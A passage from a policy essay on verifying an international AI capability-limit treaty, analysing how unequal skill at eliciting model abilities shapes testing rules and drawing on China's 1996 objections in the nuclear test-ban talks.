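| Each country tests its own model | 60 | 40 | Only A |
| Each country tests the other's model | 40 | 60 | Only B |
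| Both teams test both models, and the higher score counts | 60 | 60 | Both |
| Both teams test both models, and the lower score counts | 40 | 40 | Neither |
| Everyone uses a fixed protocol, which yields 45 | 45 | 45 | Neither |

Suppose country A is better than country B at finding out what a model can do. If each country tests its own model, A's skill makes its model more likely to be found over the limit, so A has a reason to test less thoroughly. If each country tests the other's model, A's skill helps A, because its testers find that B's model is over the limit while B's testers pass A's model.

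Counting the higher score seems fairer, because it puts both models over the limit. But B then has to accept a result that its own engineers, who got only 40, can't reproduce. They may suspect that A's testers taught the model the answers or tampered with the run. The rule also relies on A's team to work equally hard on both models, and the team has no reason to get 60 from its own country's model when B's testers can't get more than 40. If it makes only a modest effort at home, A's model scores 40 and B's scores 60, so only B's is over the limit. The sample protocol described earlier also counts the higher score, so it has this weakness.

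If testers find that a rival's model exceeds the limit, the treaty could require them to run the same method on their own country's model. Sealed logs would record whether they had done so. This would make it harder for testers to hide that they had tested the rival's model more thoroughly, but a method that works well on one model often works less well on another. A's team could choose a method tuned to B's model, so that B's model scored 60 and A's own model scored only 45.

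Counting the lower of the two teams' scores would solve B's problem, because both teams could reproduce any score that put a model over the limit. However, either country could then protect its own model by testing it badly, and perhaps no model would ever fail.

Under the fixed protocol, both models pass with 45 and neither side has to trust the other's skill. After the test, A can use its private methods to get 60 from its model, while B gets only 40 from an equally good one. A keeps a 20-point advantage, much as a country with better post-training would stay ahead under a cap on pretraining loss. A's model also performs ten points above the limit without A breaking the agreement.

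The fixed protocol is one form of an elicitable standard. Under a demonstrated standard, the result depends on whose test runs count. If only the developer's own runs count, A is over the limit with 60 and B is under it with 40. If foreign runs count too, A's testers can put B's model over the limit as soon as they get access to it. This version would probably work against China, because the leading Chinese models are open to download and the leading American ones are not. Equal access would not be enough to fix that in the example, because B's testers would still reach only 40 with A's model.

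Under a possibility standard, both models are over the limit, because a method that brings them to 70 exists even though nobody has found it. A can prove that B is in breach by showing a score of 60. B may suspect the same of A but cannot prove it, because none of its runs has scored above 40, so only A can enforce the rule even though it applies equally to both countries.

The effect also depends on what happens when a model exceeds the limit. A's score of 60 is a serious loss for B if B has to withdraw its model. If B only has to guard the model more closely, it might even welcome the score, which reveals 20 points of ability that its own engineers had missed. Better testing skill can therefore favour either country, depending on who tests which model and what follows when a model exceeds the limit.

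### China's objection in the test-ban talks

China raised a similar complaint about unequal skill in the 1990s, when governments at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva were negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear explosions. They planned a shared network of stations, the International Monitoring System, whose data every member could see. An Executive Council of 51 members would decide whether to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious event. The negotiators disagreed about whether a country could base its request for an inspection on data from its own monitoring systems, known as national technical means, which only a few advanced states had.

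China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued on 28 March 1996 that only data from the shared network should count. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), he said that allowing data from states' own instruments would put most members, especially developing countries, in an "extremely unequal position". He said the states that owned the instruments could use them selectively and harass others with dubious information. He also warned that the talks would fail if any country used its strengths to gain a "unilateral advantage" from the treaty.

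By 1 August China had softened its position. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), Sha accepted purely technical evidence from national instruments as a supplement, but still rejected evidence from spies. He complained that the chairman's draft served only "certain countries possessing advanced verification technologies".

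The draft gave evidence from national instruments the same status as data from the shared network. Sha argued that this in practice put the national evidence above the shared data, because the network had to pass a strict technical examination and the national instruments did not. Equal status can therefore favour the side whose evidence nobody else can check.

John Holum, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had spoken just before Sha. He said the United States, which wanted stronger inspections, could accept the draft only "barely". He pointed out that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, about a quarter of the council could authorise an inspection. He said questions such as what should trigger an inspection were largely "zero sum", because any change that pleased one side would displease the other.

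Holum called the draft a fair middle ground but did not directly address the claim that national technical means favoured advanced states. His main concern was whether inspections would catch and deter cheating, while Sha's was which countries would be inspected. Both concerns were reasonable, but a better instrument would not have settled Sha's.

The votes needed for an inspection show how the positions differed:

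| Proposal | Shared data only | Shared and national data | National data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original US position | Inspection unless 34 members object | Same | Same |
| China, March 1996 | 34 in favour | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Chairman's draft, June 1996 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| China's first option, August 1996 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| China's second option, August 1996 | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Final treaty, September 1996 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

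China's second option gave the least weight to the evidence that other countries would find hardest to check. Pakistan said it could accept the same scale. France had earlier suggested a compromise in which a request based only on national means would need the council's approval, while other requests would go ahead unless the council objected. Austria's ambassador supported this because it would avoid discriminating against countries without such means.

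The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) adopted the 30 votes that China had proposed but not the scale. A country may base an inspection request on technical information from its national means if it obtained that information consistently with international law, and such a request also needs only 30 votes. China got a higher threshold than the one in the draft, and the United States kept the right to use its own instruments. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, China was not entirely satisfied but considered the text "in general balanced". The treaty has not entered into force, so no country has requested an inspection under this rule.

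In an AI treaty, the agreed test would correspond to the shared network, and a country's private elicitation methods would resemble national technical means. Suppose an American laboratory used secret methods to get a score of 60 from a Chinese model that had scored 45 on the agreed test. China could raise an objection like Sha's in 1996, that the United States had chosen which model to test and that nobody else could check the result.

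China's second option suggests handling this by letting the agreed test decide a case by itself, while a score from private methods could lead only to a joint retest. Sha wanted evidence for inspections to be "truly technical, verifiable and substantial". For an AI model, that might mean a recorded run that other testers can repeat. Austria's ambassador proposed penalties for abusive requests, including paying the full cost and temporarily losing the right to make further requests. Similar penalties might discourage either country from demanding retests just to study its rival's models.

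The voting system would not carry over so easily to only two parties. If both had to agree to a retest, the accused country could veto it, and if one could decide alone, it could demand a retest of its rival at any time. A third party would probably have to judge whether the evidence justified a retest.

### Pooled teams and neutral testers

A pooled team would combine engineers from both countries and produce one score. This could solve the problem of results that B can't reproduce, because B's engineers would see how the score rose from 40 to 60. But they would also learn how to do the same with their own country's models. A's engineers would therefore have a reason to withhold their best methods, and the pooled team might do little better than B's team alone.

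The joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI shows that two national institutes can agree on one set of results. But the institutes were from friendly countries and were testing a third country's model, so neither had to worry much about teaching the other to elicit more from its models, or about putting its own country over a limit.

A neutral body would avoid some of these conflicts. In March 1996 Sha called the International Monitoring System "relatively objective and just" because it represented and served every member. An AI testing body could likewise employ staff from several countries and use the same methods for every model. China would probably accept its tests more readily than those run by an American agency.

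Neutral testers might not be very skilled, however. Seismologists can measure an explosion without knowing how to build the bomb, but getting the best from an AI model takes practice. Much of that expertise is in the companies that a limit would restrict, and hiring their engineers could make the testing body less neutral. A body without its own advanced models might score a model at 45 when A's testers score it at 60. If it had tuned its methods mainly on one country's models, it could also underestimate the other country's models more.

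Daley's proposal for a jointly trusted panel might help with results that only one side can reproduce. The panel would keep sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. A's testers could show the panel how they got 60 from B's model, and the panel could confirm that they had followed the rules without revealing the method to B. That would give B more assurance than A's word, but B would still have to trust the panel's members to understand the method and protect B's secrets too, and Daley acknowledges that the panel cannot provide assurance without that trust.

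### Sharing elicitation methods

A could give B its methods, so that both countries' testers would reach 60. B could then reproduce the result, and both teams could test both models on equal terms. But B could also use the methods outside the test. Before the exchange, A could get 60 from its model and B could get 40 from its own. Afterwards both could get 60, and A would have given up its whole advantage. Even if the treaty then took both models out of service, B could still use the methods on other models under the limit.

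Bucknall and colleagues, in their paper on cooperation between rivals, warn that sharing a testing method could also help a rival improve its models. Their example is telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers found the instruction valuable for measuring ability, and developers later built it into some reasoning models. Sharing a test for a dangerous ability carries another risk, because a developer trying to build that ability could use the scores to track its progress.

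Rivals sometimes share technology when it helps both of them. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. An elicitation method is less attractive to share because it could make the rival's models more capable.

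Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperating on test infrastructure, such as the software that runs tasks and records scores, would probably not carry the same risks as sharing advanced elicitation methods. They are also more optimistic about written protocols, as long as they cover knowledge both sides already have. The two governments could therefore build a fixed protocol from public prompts, tools and training methods. Either side could then reproduce the score, but the test would not include the secret methods that gave A its advantage.

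### A margin below the limit

The treaty could allow for those secret methods by setting the trigger below the real limit. In the example, the fixed protocol gives 45, A's testers get 60, and B's get 40. Suppose that for every model, A's testers get 15 points more than the protocol and B's get 5 fewer. To keep A from using any model that scores 50 or above with its own testers, the trigger on the protocol would have to be 35.

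| Trigger on the fixed protocol | Highest passing score | What A could get from that model | What B could get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49 | 64 | 44 |
| 35 | 34 | 49 | 29 |

The margin lowers the ability that both countries can use, but it leaves A's 20-point advantage unchanged. A larger margin would therefore make the world safer without making the agreement more equal. B could fairly complain that the treaty set a limit of 50 but held B to 29 only because A was better at elicitation.

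Separate triggers could in principle remove the difference. With a trigger of 35 for A and 55 for B, neither country could get more than 49 from its own permitted models. But A would have to reveal how much better its private methods were, and it would gain by understating their advantage. B would also have reason to understate its skill, to get a higher trigger.

Separate triggers would also fail if B published its model weights. For example, a model from B that scored 54 on the protocol would pass. B's engineers could get only 49 from it, but A's engineers could download it and get 69.
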